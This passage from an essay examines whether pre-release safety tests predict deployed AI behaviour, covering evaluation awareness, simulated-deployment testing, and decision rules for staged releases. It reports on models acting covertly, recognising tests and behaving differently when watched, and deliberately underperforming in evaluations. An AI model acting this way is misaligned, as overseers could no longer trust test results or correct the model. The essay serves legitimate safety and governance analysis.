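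Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training didn't change what it does otherwise. For recognition alone to explain the fall in its rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. That would take very good recognition, so it seems likely that some of the improvement is real, but we can't tell how much from the published rates alone. The supposition is also crude, since a model may treat a task as suspicious without deciding that it is a test.

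Researchers mostly check whether a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI said its results depended on being able to read and trust this reasoning. A model that noticed a test without writing that down would look the same as one that noticed nothing.

In their study of how models reason about their own situation, Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests, citing o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. This gives us a specific reason to doubt that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. The reason does not apply to bread, which cannot recognise a test. Replying that Hume ate his dinner misses the point, as Reid's sceptical juror does.

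Tests are still useful, because it is mainly the passes that lose value. A failed test remains informative, since a model that acts covertly even when it may have recognised a test is unlikely to be sound elsewhere.

### Tests that predicted behaviour in use

Volkswagen's deception came to light because researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll 2026) describes a comparable way to test language models. Ordinary safety evaluations cover too few situations and do not represent what users do, and models can usually recognise them as tests. The new method takes a representative sample of users' conversations with earlier models, has the unreleased model respond in those contexts, and counts how often it misbehaves.

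OpenAI says it tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour in its GPT-5 series of reasoning models, including false statements about the tools a model was using and content the company forbids. The company used conversations only from people who had agreed to share their data, and removed information linked to their accounts. Because some of the work was retrospective, the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened after release.

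Carroll reports that the simulations gave informative estimates of how often models misbehaved in use. The estimates were better than those from real conversations selected to be especially challenging, including for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The result for changed frequencies matters because anyone can predict an unchanged one by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. The models also took simulations for tests about as often as they took real conversations for tests, so recognising a test is less likely to explain their good behaviour. The method remained informative when it started from public collections of conversations, so outside researchers may be able to use it.

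This study is the best answer here to the claim that testing can provide only an illusion. It records how closely use resembled testing, where before the resemblance was only assumed. A sceptic can still object that the predictions were accurate only up to July 2026, but the same objection applies to every scientific result, and a doctor who waits for a trial in newborns is not waiting for an answer to it.

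The record has limited coverage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that simulation replaces the problem of coverage with two others. Developers have to simulate enough conversations and audit them with a method sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour. A sample of ordinary size still misses very rare failures. The conversations also come from the past, so they are less informative if people start using a model for something new. Finally, OpenAI was assessing its own products, which is a reason for others to repeat the work.

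OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for a new use, working on difficult problems for long periods. When staff began using it internally, they saw kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it designed new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

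Length alone can make a good test record misleading. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted at each step, independently of the other steps. In a task of ten steps, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1%. In a task of 1,000 steps, it is about 63%. A developer who tested only short tasks could be entirely right about those and have badly underestimated the risk of long ones. The model would not have changed, and neither would its tendency to misbehave at each step. (OpenAI also saw failures of new kinds, which this calculation does not explain.)

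The two cases are reasonably consistent. In the simulation study, researchers used people's real conversations with similar models to predict behaviour in conversations. Staff gave the long-running model tasks unlike those in the tests. We would expect tests to predict behaviour better in the first case, just as a trial in adults is a better guide to other adults than to babies.

Some tests differ from use even more. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises the standard practice of asking models to describe their values, or what they would do in imaginary situations. An AI agent in use carries out tasks with software tools. Asking a man whether he would return a lost wallet tells us something about him, perhaps mainly that he knows the right answer, but it doesn't test what he does when he finds one.

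### What the tests have to assume

If the evidence carries over in some conditions and not in others, developers should say which conditions they are relying on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require this. They were concerned with tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do certain harmful things. They listed several assumptions behind such an argument, including these:

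- The evaluators have thought of all the ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task that the test stands in for.
- The evaluators have got the model to do as well as it can.

Each of these assumptions is about a particular inference, and evidence can count for or against it. Norton and others think induction always depends on assumptions of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify the assumptions when the danger was people misusing a model, since experts can study what malicious people know and do. They saw no clear way to justify them when the danger was a model acting harmfully on its own, since it might find a route to harm that no human had thought of, or deliberately do badly in the tests. They still thought developers should run the tests, but not use them to argue that a model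 was safe unless they could defend the assumptions.

Developers can try to depend less on a model's good behaviour by arguing that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses this argument from inability. To test it, a red team, a group playing the adversary, trains or prompts the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm, and the developer sees how far the model gets. The developer then need not assume that a model with good motives in tests will have them in use, but must still assume that the model is trying its best at the task. In April 2025 the paper described the argument as appropriate for the models of the time, but warned that it might soon stop applying. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on evidence about how the models tend to behave.

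That evidence is hardest to get for the worst failures. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want a model to reject catastrophically dangerous options when it really has them, but they cannot safely give it those options to see what it does. In 2025, Arvan made the related point that no safety test had shown how a language model would behave with real power over humanity, because no model had ever had such power. This argument relies on an actual difference between testing and use, so it does not need invented functions that change at midnight.

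Developers can simulate such a situation, but a model may recognise a test more easily when it appears to control a power grid than when it is discussing cooking. They can also test milder temptations and look for a trend. Both methods are of some use, and misbehaviour in the mild cases would be a clear warning. But the simulation study succeeded because researchers could compare its predictions with what happened after release, and they have no such outcomes for catastrophic options.

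## Choosing when nobody knows whether a model will generalise

A developer with a new model has to decide what to do with it, even if tests cannot settle how it will behave in use. Keeping it unreleased is also a choice and has consequences. Hume had to rely on bread to nourish him, but a developer can choose how much to rely on the tests by releasing the model to everyone, to a few people or to nobody. The need to act doesn't show which of these choices is best.

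### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. A roulette player faces risk, while someone opening the first restaurant in a new town faces uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat deep uncertainty as another name for Knight's uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term more widely, to include disagreement about how a system works and how to value the results.

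Engineers deciding whether to release a medical AI model may disagree for different reasons. One may put the chance that the model will behave differently in use than in testing at 1% and another at 30%, because they disagree about what training does to models. A third may accept either figure but care more than the other two do about the patients who would benefit from an early release.

### Three rules and one table

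Suppose that a developer is choosing between a wide release, a staged release to a small group under close watch, and holding the model back. The values below are invented, and the last two columns follow from the first two:

| | Behaves as in tests | Behaves differently | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Staged release | 60 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
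| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

To find an act's expected value, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. If *p* is the chance that the model behaves differently in use, the expected values are:

- wide release, 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*
- staged release, 60(1 − *p*) − 80*p* = 60 − 140*p*
- holding back, 0

Wide release has the highest expected value if *p* is below 1/24, or about 4.2%. Staging is best between there and 3/7, or about 43%, and holding back is best above that. In the earlier example, where 1,000 passes left a 5.3% chance that a model was sound only in tests, the developer should stage the release. The engineer who says 1% should favour wide release, and the one who says 30% should favour staging. They could average their estimates to get 15.5%, which also favours staging, but they would have no evidence for that figure beyond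 their two guesses.

Other rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, we choose the act with the best worst case. Holding back can't score below 0, so under maximin we would hold back, even if a wide release that went well were worth a million.

Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic, and in a 1951 review of Wald's book he suggested minimax regret instead. The regret of an act is how far it falls short of the best act available in the same circumstances. If the model behaves as in tests, wide release is best, so staging falls short by 40 and holding back by 100. If it behaves differently, holding back is best, so staging falls short by 80 and wide release by 1,000. Minimax regret means choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staging, at 80. The result is fairly close, since holding back would be the choice if a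 failed staged release fell short by 120 instead of 80.

Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not rank these rules. Theorists agree that nobody should choose an act if another is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some, but this principle doesn't eliminate any row of this table.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026), minimax regret often favours a mixture of options. A health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better, and can give each to part of the population, would divide the patients between them under this rule but give everyone the same treatment under maximin. If the only options to mix were wide release and holding back, a developer using Manski's formula would give the model to one user in eleven. If benefits and harms were proportional to the number of users, this would be worth about 9 if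 the model behaved as in tests and −91 if it didn't. The staged release in the table does better in both cases because we assumed that the developer can choose the users who would benefit most and step in when something goes wrong. Without those advantages, a staged release would only scale down the benefits and harms of a wide release.

### What the rules take for granted

To use any of the three rules, we need a list of acts, a list of circumstances, and a value for each act in each circumstance. Manski points out that decision theory takes these as given and leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. The values depend on causal beliefs. We can put −80 in the table only if we think that fewer users means less harm, that staff will notice trouble, and that withdrawing the model will end it. These beliefs come from experience with earlier models and other software, so we are using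 induction before we apply a rule.

Maximin also depends on trusting the past, even though it considers only worst cases. Suppose the developer takes global doubt seriously and grants that any act might have any effect in the table. Holding the model back might then lead to a loss of 1,000, and wide release might be the only way to avoid it. Every act has the same worst case, −1,000, and the same largest regret, 1,100, so neither maximin nor minimax regret favours any of them. Equal probabilities would also give a tie, as they did for the woman who gave her past meals no weight.

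Minimax regret has practical uses in climate policy, and these also depend on causal beliefs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares each policy with the best available one in each of 100 possible states of the world. This comparison requires a model of what each policy would do in each state, though not an estimate of how likely each state is.

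Deep uncertainty therefore limits how far we can rely on induction, but we still need it. A developer may have no good estimate of how likely its model is to behave differently, yet still have good reason to think that a fault will do less damage among a thousand users than among a hundred million.

The choice of circumstances to list also matters. Dominitz and Manski warn against assuming knowledge that nobody has, and against being a "nihilist" who ignores credible information and treats far too much as possible. Their advice to list the realistic possibilities is close to Hume's mitigated scepticism. But they admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague. The two engineers could easily disagree about how to apply them.

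### Release conditions in 2026

Developers' plans in 2026 set conditions for release and, increasingly, for training and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for three stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, the company tries to prevent misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model at scale.

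OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would form a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

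According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed at the end of November that all developers should have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Two of OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Their position is close to maximin, since it gives up any benefit, however large, to avoid the worst outcome.

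On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and that regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, which developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these thresholds, although the figures determine how much doubt a regulator will tolerate. With the values in our table, a regulator maximising expected value would refuse a wide release whenever the chance of different behaviour was above 4.2%.

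The outline also includes staging inside companies, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Any such law also has to settle what happens when the evaluators have not reached a conclusion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, a United States government body that tests AI models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the developer could therefore release the model just as it could after a favourable result. Anthropic's June proposal to Congress would instead let the government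 block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026). It would apply only to the largest developers and to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

These were still proposals, and companies did much of the testing themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact under which leading AI companies police themselves. Outside evaluators have less reason to want a favourable result, but they too must infer how a model will behave in use from what they observe beforehand.

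### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to list their assumptions and justify them. The list would be public, unless publishing it would help someone do harm, and outside experts would review the justifications. If a developer gave no list or its justifications were inadequate, regulators could stop further development and some kinds of deployment.

This would help people who disagree about probabilities. The engineers who say 1% and 30% may find that they differ mainly over whether the model can recognise tests, and they can then look for evidence about that. A published list would also show which causal beliefs a developer relied on to estimate the effects of a staged release.

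The proposal does not remove deep uncertainty, however. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would stop development unless reviewers judged that the assumptions held "with very high probability". Reviewers may be unable to agree on that probability, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Barnett and Thiergart place it on the developer, so development stops if the disagreement is not resolved. That is reasonable if stopping is safe and sacrifices little, but developers often deny that this is the case.

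### The costs of holding back

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also called building it too fast reckless. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable.

Caution can require more computing and delay training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that Amodei considers this a substantial delay because Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead.

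These losses can change which option the rules select. Suppose that if the developer holds back, a less careful rival will take its place, making holding back worth −100 instead of 0. Staging is then better than holding back whether or not the model behaves as it did in tests, so all three rules exclude holding back. The same is true for any loss above 80. But estimating the loss requires a forecast about rivals, customers and governments, which may be no better supported than a forecast about the model. Someone who distrusts the tests because conditions may change should be just as wary of confident predictions about competitors.

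Developers also have a stake in this forecast, because they earn money from releases and do not bear all of the harm. If a company bore only a fifth of the harm, its losses in the table would be 200 for a wide release and 16 for a staged one. Wide release would then have the highest expected value for the company up to a chance of about 18%, instead of 4.2%. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the conditions. Common rules could also keep careful developers from losing ground to their rivals. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards.

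Regulators can make mistakes too. Amodei warned in June that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information they need. His warning applies to blocking a model as much as to allowing it.

### When trouble appears only at full scale

The case for staging depends partly on what the developer learns from the first stage. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of doing serious harm in wide use, and a harmful model has a 90% chance of revealing the problem during a staged release. If the stage reveals no problem, the chance of harm falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, which is low enough for expected value to favour wide release. If the stage had only a 50% chance of revealing the problem, the figure would be about 11%, and the developer should keep the release small.

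But a small release may lack some of the conditions that cause harm. Millions of copies of a model may affect one another in ways that a few hundred do not, and criminals may ignore a model until many businesses depend on it. If the problem can appear only at full scale, the first stage will show no sign of it whether or not the model is dangerous. However long that stage lasts, the chance of harm stays at 20% and the expected value of wide release at −120.

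Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar problem about successive models. Developers who plan to stop when they see warning signs assume that, as they use more computing power in training, these signs will appear well before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one, since the signs and the danger may have a common cause and appear together.

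Even if this objection is right, a staged release is still a safer first step than a wide one because it puts fewer people at risk. But the objection is a reason not to expand just because the last stage showed no problems. If harm grows gradually with the number of users, a developer can keep doubling that number and catch the trouble while it is still fairly small, but even smaller steps may give no warning if harm begins suddenly at some unknown number. Before expanding, the developer should be able to say which failures the last stage could have revealed, and why it expects any others to give some warning first.
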